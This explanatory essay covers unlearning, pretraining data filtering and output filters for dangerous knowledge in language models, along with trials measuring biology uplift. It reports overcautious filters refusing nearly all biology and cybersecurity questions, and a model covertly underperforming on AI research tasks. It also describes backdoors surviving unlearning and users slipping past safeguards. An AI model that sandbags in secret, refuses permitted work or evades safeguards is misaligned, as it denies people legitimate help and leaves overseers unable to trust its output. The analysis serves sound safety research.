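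A low score can be misleading too. A model that chose the right answer only 5 percent of the time would almost certainly know many of the answers, because guessing would rarely score that low. Even a model that scored 25 percent could still know the facts but no longer be able to express them in the test's format.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because someone who knows every ingredient and temperature may still not know how to combine them. But the uncertainty about low scores is the more serious problem when the goal is only to find out whether a fact is gone.

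### Retraining to reveal hidden facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that distinguishes lost facts from hidden ones:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could guess from one another, such as the exact years of unrelated historical events.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
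4. Ask it about the remaining fifth.

Retraining a model on the years of some events can't restore the years of others if unlearning erased them, because a model can't work out the date of a particular earthquake from the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. But if unlearning only trained the model not to output these facts, retraining on some of them may reverse that training and bring back the rest.

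Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers, using three sets of facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pre-training. They considered only cases in which unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. Retraining brought back knowledge of facts left out of the retraining, and the unlearned models scored at least 88 percent as high on these facts as the original model did after the same retraining.

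That ratio includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60 percent on a four-option multiple-choice test, complete removal would still give a ratio of about 42 percent, because random guessing would score about 25 percent. But 88 percent is far above that. The result also weakens Li and colleagues' evidence that CUT had removed knowledge. Simple classifiers they trained on the unlearned models' activations barely beat chance, but information can remain in the weights without appearing in the activations.

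When the researchers instead taught the model random birthdays in an extra round of training and then unlearned them, retraining did not bring them back. Tests such as TOFU, which teach a model about made-up authors in the same way, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts from pre-training. The same may be true of the invented families that Wu and colleagues used, which suggests that deep unlearning is even harder for real facts.

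The test needs facts that don't imply one another, or retraining would teach the model the answers to the final questions. Deeb and Roger therefore had to filter WMDP, because several of its questions relied on the same information and others tested skills. Their definition of complete removal has the same limit. It requires that the weights after unlearning would be the same, apart from random variation, if the answer had been different. This makes sense for whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, but not for a fact that follows from related facts.

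### Facts that a whole subject implies

The hard case is a subject like high-school chemistry, which Bogen and colleagues say implies the formulas of toxic molecules. To make one of these formulas unobtainable, a developer has to block every way of deriving it from what students learn.

In the family experiments, a developer could break a route by deleting a fact about one person. Wu and colleagues kept the rules of inference fixed and removed only facts. In chemistry, the routes depend on general principles that also explain thousands of harmless molecules, so there may be no small set of facts to delete. A developer could remove the formula, but a model that retained the principles could derive it again.

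A ban on facts therefore works best for arbitrary details, such as the 12 °C in the bread recipe. Little else in baking implies that exact temperature, and few people need it for anything else. Banning the 16 hours would work poorly, because a model can calculate the time from the temperature and general information about yeast.

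## General ability

The widest unit a developer can choose is the ability to produce or complete the forbidden procedure, whether or not the model has stored it. Suppose a baker asks a model that has never seen the sourdough recipe how to get more aroma. The model suggests a longer, cooler rest, plans a series of test loaves and prompts the baker for the results. When the baker reports that the best dough rested for 16 hours at 12 °C, the model writes out the whole recipe. A ban on the ability would cover this help, but a ban on stored text or facts would miss it because the two secret numbers came from the baker's tests.

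### Three meanings of "capability"

Researchers use the word "capability" for three things that a developer has to measure in different ways.

| Term | What it compares | Bread example |
|---|---|---|
| Derived capability | A model with the same model retrained without certain documents | A model plans new doughs better because it trained on a baking school's notes |
| Success on a task | A model's answers with a standard | A model picks the right resting temperature in a test |
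| Uplift | What a user achieves with the model and without it | A beginner bakes a good loaf only with the model's help |

Yoon and colleagues illustrate derived capability with mathematics. A company trains its model, without permission, on step-by-step solutions that another company's model generated, and its model gets better at mathematics in general. If the model then has to unlearn the solutions, the company could make it refuse every question in that dataset. The model would pass an unlearning test on those questions but keep the skill it gained from the solutions.

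Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend testing on different problems and comparing the results with those of a retrained reference model. Suppose the original model solves 70 percent of the new problems and the retrained one solves 55 percent. Successful unlearning should bring the score down to about 55 percent. If it stays at 70 percent, the solutions still influence the model, and if it falls to zero, the company has removed far more than the solutions contributed.

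The same definition covers hidden behavior. An attacker can add "poisoned" examples to the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which unlearning often failed to remove this behavior, even though the forget set contained only poisoned examples.

Derived capability is a poor unit for dangerous procedures because it depends on where an ability came from. A model that learned to plan doughs from permitted cookbooks would be just as useful to the baker. Success on a task avoids this problem, but a high score doesn't show that a person could bake anything with the model's answers. Uplift is closest to what the developer cares about, but it is the hardest to measure.

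### The almost-general-purpose computer

An ability may be impossible to remove without damaging many others. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this argument about computers in *The Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer*, a Princeton CITP blog post that Boing Boing quoted in *Turing-complete is not a crime* (October 2002). Someone at a conference had told Felten that politicians in Washington saw the general-purpose computer as a threat to copyright and to the future. Felten replied that a designer has only two choices: a general-purpose computer, which can do everything that any other computer can, or a special-purpose device, which can do only a tiny fraction of what people might want to compute.

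Felten admitted that he had no simple explanation of why nothing lies in between. Part of the reason is that every program consists of the same few basic operations, such as adding, comparing and moving numbers. Copying a pirated film takes the same operations as copying a family photograph, so a machine that lacked them couldn't copy either one.

The argument can be adapted to language models:

1. Carrying out a dangerous procedure takes general skills, such as planning, calculating and finding out what went wrong.
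2. Useful work takes the same skills.
3. A model with these skills can combine them into the dangerous procedure.
4. A developer therefore cannot remove the ability without harming useful work.

The third step is the weakest. A model with excellent general skills may still lack a particular piece of information, just as a general-purpose computer still needs a program. For example, a model can't work out the 12 °C from arithmetic alone. If a procedure depends on information from a few documents, the developer may be able to leave those documents out of training and lose little else.

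### Leaving a subject out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtering aimed to keep them from learning the proxy knowledge covered by WMDP's biology questions.

The filter had two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the target subject. A program then searched every training document for these terms. More than 90 percent of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
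2. A small classifier, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, read the rest and estimated whether each one contained proxy knowledge. Documents above a threshold were left out.

The researchers also tried a stronger filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms. It removed 8.4 percent of the documents from the main part of training and 9.4 percent from a final stage with more scientific text. The weaker version used the classifier only in the final stage, where it removed about 5 percent. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

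To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues had to adjust the WMDP biology test, because always choosing the longest answer would score 46 percent. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions that measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so it could not compare the options to rule some out.

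On this second test the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions, but a method called circuit breaking reduced those scores further. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text while preserving them on harmless text. The filtered models held up much better against later training, however, resisting 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens from the forbidden subject.

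The loss of other knowledge appeared to be small. The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. However, the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of harmless knowledge because those subjects overlapped too much with WMDP. A filter would probably do the most damage in these subjects, so the results don't rule out a substantial loss for a medical student. The models were also weak for their size, which makes it harder to know what the same filter would do to a strong one.

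O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as writing insults, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. By this reasoning, a filter could remove the 12 °C rest more easily than a habit of giving careless baking advice. They also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information, using rewritten versions of the scientific documents. This did not clearly work better than filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the forbidden subject.

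### Putting the information back

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when it is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked the questions with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

This result limits how far filtering can answer Felten's argument. The filter removed information but left the model's general ability to use it, much as deleting a program leaves a computer able to run it if it is reinstalled. A baker could paste the sourdough recipe into the prompt and ask the filtered model to adjust it for a larger loaf or explain why the crust is pale. AI systems that search the web can fetch such recipes themselves.

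O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the page can also read it, so the model adds little. That is true of a clear recipe but less true of one written in professional shorthand, because most of a beginner's uplift would then come from the model's explanations.

Circuit breaking helped here too, since models trained with it often failed to answer even when the abstract contained the answer. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract. A model's ability to use supplied information can be an advantage for a company that keeps the model on its own servers. The company could train the model without the dangerous knowledge and give trusted users a separate database that contains it.

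### Smaller cuts and removable modules

In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested a similar filter in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, using a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on dangerous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would give 25, with no significant loss on other tests. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction because the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the experiment is weak evidence about what filtering would remove from a stronger model.

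They also found that a good score on sample documents did not guarantee a good filter. Their most accurate classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, scored 0.96 out of 1 on documents generated by versions of the same model. But when they added it to the filter as a second check, the trained model's score on dangerous questions rose slightly. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the samples.

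Removing a whole document because one sentence in it is dangerous also removes its harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This removed as much medical ability as filtering whole documents did, and reduced ability in other subjects less. It also worked better on larger models. The largest filtered model would need about 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered one to reach the same performance on medical text.

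Filtering can work on a subject as large as medicine, but the developer has to be willing to give up the model's knowledge of that subject. A hospital would have little use for a model without medical knowledge, even one that did well in other subjects.

A filter also needs accurate labels, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies labeling at scale as the main difficulty with filtering. It proposes confining the dangerous knowledge to certain weights during training and deleting those weights afterward. Knowledge from unlabeled text can still end up mostly in those weights, because the parts of the model that already handle the subject tend to absorb more of it. The paper cites earlier work in which such methods succeeded even when developers had found only half the harmful examples.

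*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology module learns from the text more often than the shared weights do. Deleting the module then removes most of what the model learned about virology. In a model with 800 million weights, one training run with four modules matched five separately filtered models. The four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, so a vetted virology laboratory could get a version with the virology module that other users don't get.

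When half the training data had no labels, GRAM isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did. It also resisted later training on harmful data, while an unlearning method applied after training did not. Anthropic had not used it in its production models when the paper appeared in July 2026.

Roland and colleagues tested models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger a model was, the further it fell behind an unfiltered model of the same size on the removed subject. But the larger models were still better at that subject than the smaller ones. A developer who looks only at the gap between filtered and unfiltered models could conclude that removal gets safer with size, even though users of a larger model can do more in that subject.

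### How to measure uplift

Tests of a model alone can't show what a person would achieve with it. An uplift trial compares people who have the model (the treatment group) with similar people who don't (the control group). Assigning people to the groups at random makes it unlikely that one group starts with much better bakers. The researchers choose the outcome in advance, such as baking an acceptable loaf within three batches. They can then calculate

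risk ratio = share who succeed with the model ÷ share who succeed without it

If 30 of 100 beginners succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the risk ratio is 1.5. Luck could account for some of the difference, so researchers also report a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true ratio in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. Here the interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.5. Because it includes 1, the trial is compatible with no benefit, but also with the model more than doubling a beginner's chance of success.

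The result depends on what the control group may use. Most trials give the control group ordinary internet access, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices who used Beam, a model from the company Reflection, with novices who used another AI model, Kimi K3. That comparison measures how much Beam's release adds to what people can already get. A model could show no benefit in this comparison and still greatly help someone who would otherwise use a search engine. Reflection's trial was also too small for a statistically significant result.

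### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on laboratory work so far. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet and AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76). The AI group had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual safety classifiers. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available near the end of the trial.

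Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks were harmless but resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio |
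|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The first row shows the main outcome, with four people succeeding in one group and five in the other. Its confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the control group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

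A later statistical model combining all five tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis was not planned in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Someone who gets further before failing may succeed with more time, so a modest benefit is more believable than the main outcome alone suggests.

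### Novices at a computer

Uplift was much larger in a study without laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some sets. Ten people without a science background alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who could program, were randomly assigned to one of these conditions for longer tasks. The models were again from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

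Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets with an expert comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. Nearly 90 percent of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

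The study was small, participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the published questions online. But these weaknesses probably don't explain an effect this large. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

### Writing a plan or improving one

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, used a larger group to test an unreleased model for Amazon. They asked 527 non-experts to write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and nobody carried out any part of a plan. Most participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject.

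One group wrote a plan using only the internet, a second used the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan using only the internet and revised it with the model the next day. This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model.

For uplift to count as "material," Gupta and colleagues required both new and revised plans to show a statistically significant gain of at least 10 percent of a rating scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In the chemical domain, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69 percent of cases, but the plans did not improve enough to meet it. Excellent answers are therefore weak evidence of uplift, since a control group may do nearly as well with a search engine.

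Requiring both kinds of plan to improve could miss a danger. In at least one domain, the model made one kind significantly better and the other significantly worse. A model that helps only people who start from nothing would not count as giving uplift, although the developer may most want to stop those people. Amazon added safeguards before release, and Gupta and colleagues report that the revised model no longer exceeded their thresholds.

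### Tacit skill and the missing piece

A good plan may still fail if the person following it can't carry it out. Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to put into words and usually learn by practice, such as feeling when dough has been folded enough. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text only describes. In the AI group, 40 percent never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

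Tacit skill explains only some of the failures. Researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half the control group managed it. The AI group had more trouble choosing and joining pieces of DNA, partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. More accurate models could fix those mistakes even if users' manual skills didn't improve.

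Trials of novices also provide little evidence about a user who lacks only one piece of a procedure. Suppose one sentence about the resting step raises a professional baker's chance of making the loaf from 5 to 95 percent, while hours of help raise a beginner's from 1 to 10 percent. A trial with 99 beginners and one professional would find an average gain of about 10 percentage points, and the professional's much larger gain would barely affect that average.

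In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI models and 0.37 with the internet alone, although none of their plans was fully viable. These were written tasks, so the results don't show how much AI would help a trained biologist in a laboratory.

Uplift depends on the user, as enablement does in patent law, so a developer cannot determine it from a model's weights alone. It is therefore more useful for deciding how much protection a model needs than for specifying what an unlearning algorithm should remove.

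### What stronger reasoning changes

The models in both novice biology studies date from 2025, and models released since then reason much better. Trials in other fields have a similar delay. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomized medical trial tested a model released 21 months earlier. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The small effect they found therefore applies to 2025 models, not current ones, and the models' mistakes with DNA sequences are the finding most likely to be out of date.

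Stronger reasoning weakens filters that remove facts but leave the principles behind them. If a model can work out how long dough needs at each temperature, a baker has only 32 temperatures left to test. A model that plans experiments well can reduce this number by choosing each test based on the earlier results. If the loaf gets steadily better up to the best temperature and steadily worse beyond it, and the baker can always tell which of two loaves is better, the model can find the best of the 32 temperatures in seven batches.

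OpenAI examined this kind of ability when it tested whether a model could improve a standard laboratory method for joining pieces of DNA, a task that requires more than recalling the published version. The title of an online discussion, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises the same difficulty for removable modules. Deleting a module may only delay a model that can learn after release and work out what is missing.

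Users also need less skill to work with better models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices using models did worse than the models alone, partly because they didn't know what to ask. A system that asks its own questions, searches for missing pages and checks the user's photographs could close much of that gap. Uplift would then approach what the model can do alone, and supplying information in the prompt would no longer take any skill.

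Leaving information out of the training data still gives some protection when tests are slow and expensive, because reasoning cannot replace every experiment. The baker still has to make seven loaves, and each batch takes at least 16 hours if it rests at 12 °C. But if a capable model can work out the procedure from a textbook in an afternoon, removing the facts would achieve little, and the developer would have to control what the model helps people do.

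## Where output filters draw the line

An output filter can block help with a procedure even when the model is capable of working it out, but it still needs a unit. The rules that developers have published for their filters mostly use four kinds. If the sourdough recipe were forbidden, they would work like this:

- A topic rule would block every answer about sourdough.
- A rule about detail would block "16 hours at 12 °C" but allow "a long, cool rest".
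- A procedure rule would block help with any step of making the loaf, in any wording.
- A purpose rule would block an answer for someone who seems to want the forbidden loaf, but allow the same answer for a food inspector.

Most filters in use combine several of these.

### Anthropic's written lists

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trains from a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted classes of content. Its example constitution, on chemical weapons, forbids conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponizing any chemical in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as help with getting around controls on those chemicals. The permitted list includes school chemistry, household cleaning products, fermentation in food production, and the chemistry of cooking and baking.

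The unit of forbidden content is mainly a procedure involving a listed substance. A question about the history of the convention should get an answer even if it names the same chemicals, because it involves none of the forbidden activities. Some entries on the forbidden list are broader. Read literally, the entry for data on how to access chemical laboratories would cover a new student's question about opening hours.

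Anthropic turns the lists into a filter in three steps:

1. A model without safety training writes questions in each class and answers to them.
2. Language models paraphrase and translate these examples, so that each class covers many wordings.
3. Anthropic trains other models, called classifiers, to tell the forbidden examples from the permitted ones. One checks the user's question and another checks the answer.

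The permitted list works much like a retain set in unlearning. Sharma and colleagues found that a clearer and fuller permitted list reduced wrongful refusals.

After each token, the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can so read an answer as the model writes it, but they may see harmful text before the classifier stops the answer. This happened in 1.17 percent of the attacks in one automated test.

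A filter's threshold matters as much as its list. An early version of Anthropic's filter, tuned to resist attacks, refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. After Anthropic expanded the permitted list, adjusted the thresholds and improved the training examples, a version for the same subjects refused about 1.74 percent. The chemical-weapons version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

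*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the written lists but reduces the compute needed for checking. A simple classifier reads the guarded model's activations on all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic that began in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests as ones to refuse.

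### OpenAI's topic check and threat taxonomy

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a biology monitor that also has two stages. The first is a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model determines which class of a threat taxonomy the answer belongs to, and so whether the user may see it. These are the most important classes, with bread equivalents added.

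| Class | What it covers | Bread equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help associated with real weapons work and unlikely to have a legitimate use | Getting the forbidden loaf past inspectors |
| High-risk dual use | Help that meaningfully enables someone to design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating biological agent | "Rest the dough for 16 hours at 12 °C" |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work | Why cool dough rises slowly |

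The topic check only selects what the reasoning model examines. The decision to block depends on other units. Purpose separates weaponization from dual use, while procedure and detail separate high from low risk. OpenAI also trained the model itself never to give "detailed actionable assistance" on dual-use topics.

The high-risk class explicitly includes work on vaccines and medicines. A vaccine researcher who asks for a detailed method therefore gets no answer even if the monitor works perfectly. OpenAI addresses this with a special access program that lets vetted customers get detailed dual-use answers but no help with weaponization.

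A topic is easier to define than a hazard, and an overly broad first stage does little harm beyond using extra computation, because the second stage makes the decision. But the second stage can't catch dangerous content that the first stage misses. In OpenAI's tests, the topic classifier found 96 percent of the biology conversations, and the reasoning model found 83.8 percent of the dangerous content in a set of difficult cases. If their errors were independent, the two stages together would catch about 80 percent. Some of the difficult cases were attacks that had defeated an earlier version, so the figure for ordinary harmful requests could be higher.

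OpenAI still used this design a year later. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its use for chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier reads the model's activations. If they suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to continue.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that used a much wider unit, close to a whole topic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the filter initially blocked almost all biology questions. The system sent blocked requests to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Users would usually still get an answer, but from a model without the abilities that worried Anthropic.

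Anthropic gave two reasons for starting with such a broad filter. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. Purpose is also hard to infer in this field. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

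In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, then retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

Fable 5's filter also has what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a band of very likely harmless content that it blocks anyway. Because of this margin, someone who reads only the list of content Anthropic considers dangerous will underestimate how much the filter blocks.

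For cybersecurity, Anthropic published four classes:

| Class | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defenses by breaking in | Block until Anthropic can verify users better |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
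| Benign | Fixing a known flaw | Allow |

Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk class differ in context, namely who is doing the work and with whose permission. A filter usually can't determine either from the text, so Anthropic blocks the procedure even though it would prefer to judge the purpose.

The rule on finding software flaws uses another unit, uplift. It blocks the search for flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, so a forbidden answer could become permitted when a competitor releases a better model. The rule avoids withholding what users can get elsewhere, but Anthropic has to keep checking what other models can do.

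### Complaints from users

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent testing company, soon saw refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 also refused about 35 percent of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and the system switched models partway through tasks after flagging science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

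Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had also covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and Anthropic withdrew the policy in June. Its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, now lists a narrow set of AI development tasks among those that lead to a visible fallback.

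Even someone who accepts the restriction has a strong reason to object to enforcing it secretly. A researcher who sees a refusal can use another tool or ask for an exception, but if the model covertly performs worse, the researcher may blame the experiment and draw a false conclusion from it.

Biologists still have reason to complain about the visible limits, since Anthropic's help page does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. The company replies that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, so it wants to give researchers access through verification programs.

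### How many harmless answers are blocked

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Let b be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Then

harmless requests blocked per harmful one blocked = f(1 − b) ÷ (c × b)

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter blocks 95 percent of harmful requests. A million requests then include 100 harmful ones, and the filter blocks 95 of them. The table uses Anthropic's published refusal rates as values of f.

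| Version of Anthropic's filter | Harmless requests blocked (f) | Number per million requests | Number per harmful request blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 44% | 440,000 | 4,600 |
| Improved version | 1.74% | 17,400 | 183 |
| Chemical weapons only | 0.38% | 3,800 | 40 |
| 2026 version | 0.05% | 500 | 5 |

The 1 in 10,000 and the 95 percent are both assumptions, although the chemical-weapons version blocked about 95 percent of attacks in an automated test. Some of the requests that Anthropic's filters refused may have been harmful, so the last column is probably somewhat too high.

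Even at 0.05 percent, about five of every six blocked requests would be harmless. To block only one harmless request for each harmful one, the filter could block at most about 1 in 10,500 harmless requests. If only one request in a million were harmful, the 2026 version would block more than 500 harmless requests for each harmful one.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused. If 1 percent of requests concerned chemistry or biology and all the mistaken refusals were among them, an overall rate of 0.05 percent would be 5 percent in those subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions.

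Tests within one subject better show what a biologist would experience. The biosecurity organization SecureBio has a test called BioTIER, which includes prompts a model should refuse and prompts it should answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card gives these results for two of the company's models with safeguards on. The last column assumes that 1 biology request in 10,000 is harmful.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests allowed | Harmless refusals per harmful one |
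|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% | 151 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% | 567 |

On these figures, Astra refuses about 2,200 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request it refuses. That could be worthwhile if one harmful answer might contribute to an epidemic, but not if the answer could do little harm. Harmless requests in real use may also be easier to recognize than those in the test, in which case Astra would refuse fewer of them.

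The benefit is smaller if a malicious user can choose another model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that even the best-scoring downloadable model refused fewer than half of the prompts on dangerous topics. SecureBio estimated that downloadable models were only about four months behind closed ones in capability.

In published error rates, developers count a refusal as a mistake only if their own policy permitted the answer, so refusing a vaccine researcher's question counts as a success if the question falls into OpenAI's high-risk class. A broader policy can therefore improve a filter's measured accuracy while blocking more legitimate work.

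### One answer, a conversation or an account

A filter's unit also depends on how much text it evaluates at once. The answer "Yes, but four degrees cooler" reveals nothing by itself, but it may complete the recipe if the user has just asked about resting the dough at 16 °C. Anthropic's first system evaluated questions and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that evaluates each answer with the preceding conversation. People paid to defeat the filters found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 on the newer one. The newer rate is about half the earlier one, but two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

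Fable 5's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A user can therefore trigger a fallback with someone else's words, for instance by attaching a long cookbook that contains the forbidden recipe. A user who then switches back to Fable 5 may trigger another fallback, because the original text is still in the conversation.

Answers that are harmless on their own can add up to forbidden content, as under the compilation rule in secrecy law. OpenAI therefore assesses cybersecurity risk across whole operations as well as single answers, and it reviews accounts that pass risk thresholds. It may then apply stricter limits, suggest a trusted access program, or ban the user. OpenAI concedes that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" in a field where attackers and defenders do similar work. For its Opus 5 models, Anthropic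 also uses signs that an account is trustworthy to reduce wrongful blocks.

Judging an account gives a developer more evidence of the user's purpose, but it may not be enough. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). The company found about 35 research efforts of concern in 30 days of activity (McPhillips, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, 2026). In the five cases Anthropic described, users had got around regional restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their research, but the company could not be certain whether they meant harm or were doing legitimate science.

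Defining forbidden content by purpose thus leaves the developer to act on suspicion, and it requires keeping or summarizing more of what people write. OpenAI has agreed not to retain the answers it generates for some business customers. It can still screen each answer, but it has less history from which to judge an account.

### The description inside the filter

Any filter needs a description of the content it forbids. In Anthropic's system, that description consists of the written lists and whatever the classifiers learned from the examples. Because those examples include forbidden answers, the developer has to create and guard a collection of the content it wants to keep from users.

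Developers publish only part of the description of what their filters block. Anthropic's chemical-weapons list names classes of activity without explaining how to carry them out. OpenAI publishes its main definitions, but it shared the detailed scenarios it uses to test its biology safeguards only with selected outside experts, because the scenarios could be information hazards. Other researchers can debate the published classes, but they can't check where the filters divide general explanations from detailed ones.

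Classifiers that read activations rely on the guarded model for part of their description of forbidden content, because they look for patterns that appear when the model processes a forbidden subject. If a developer removed that subject from the model, the patterns might weaken or disappear, and the classifier would probably need retraining. Developers can combine removal and filtering, but they can't assume that a filter will work as well after the model changes.

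### Can any filter judge meaning reliably?

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that perfect filtering by meaning is impossible. Its first argument concerns computer programs, which language models can write. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can correctly sort every possible program into harmful and harmless.

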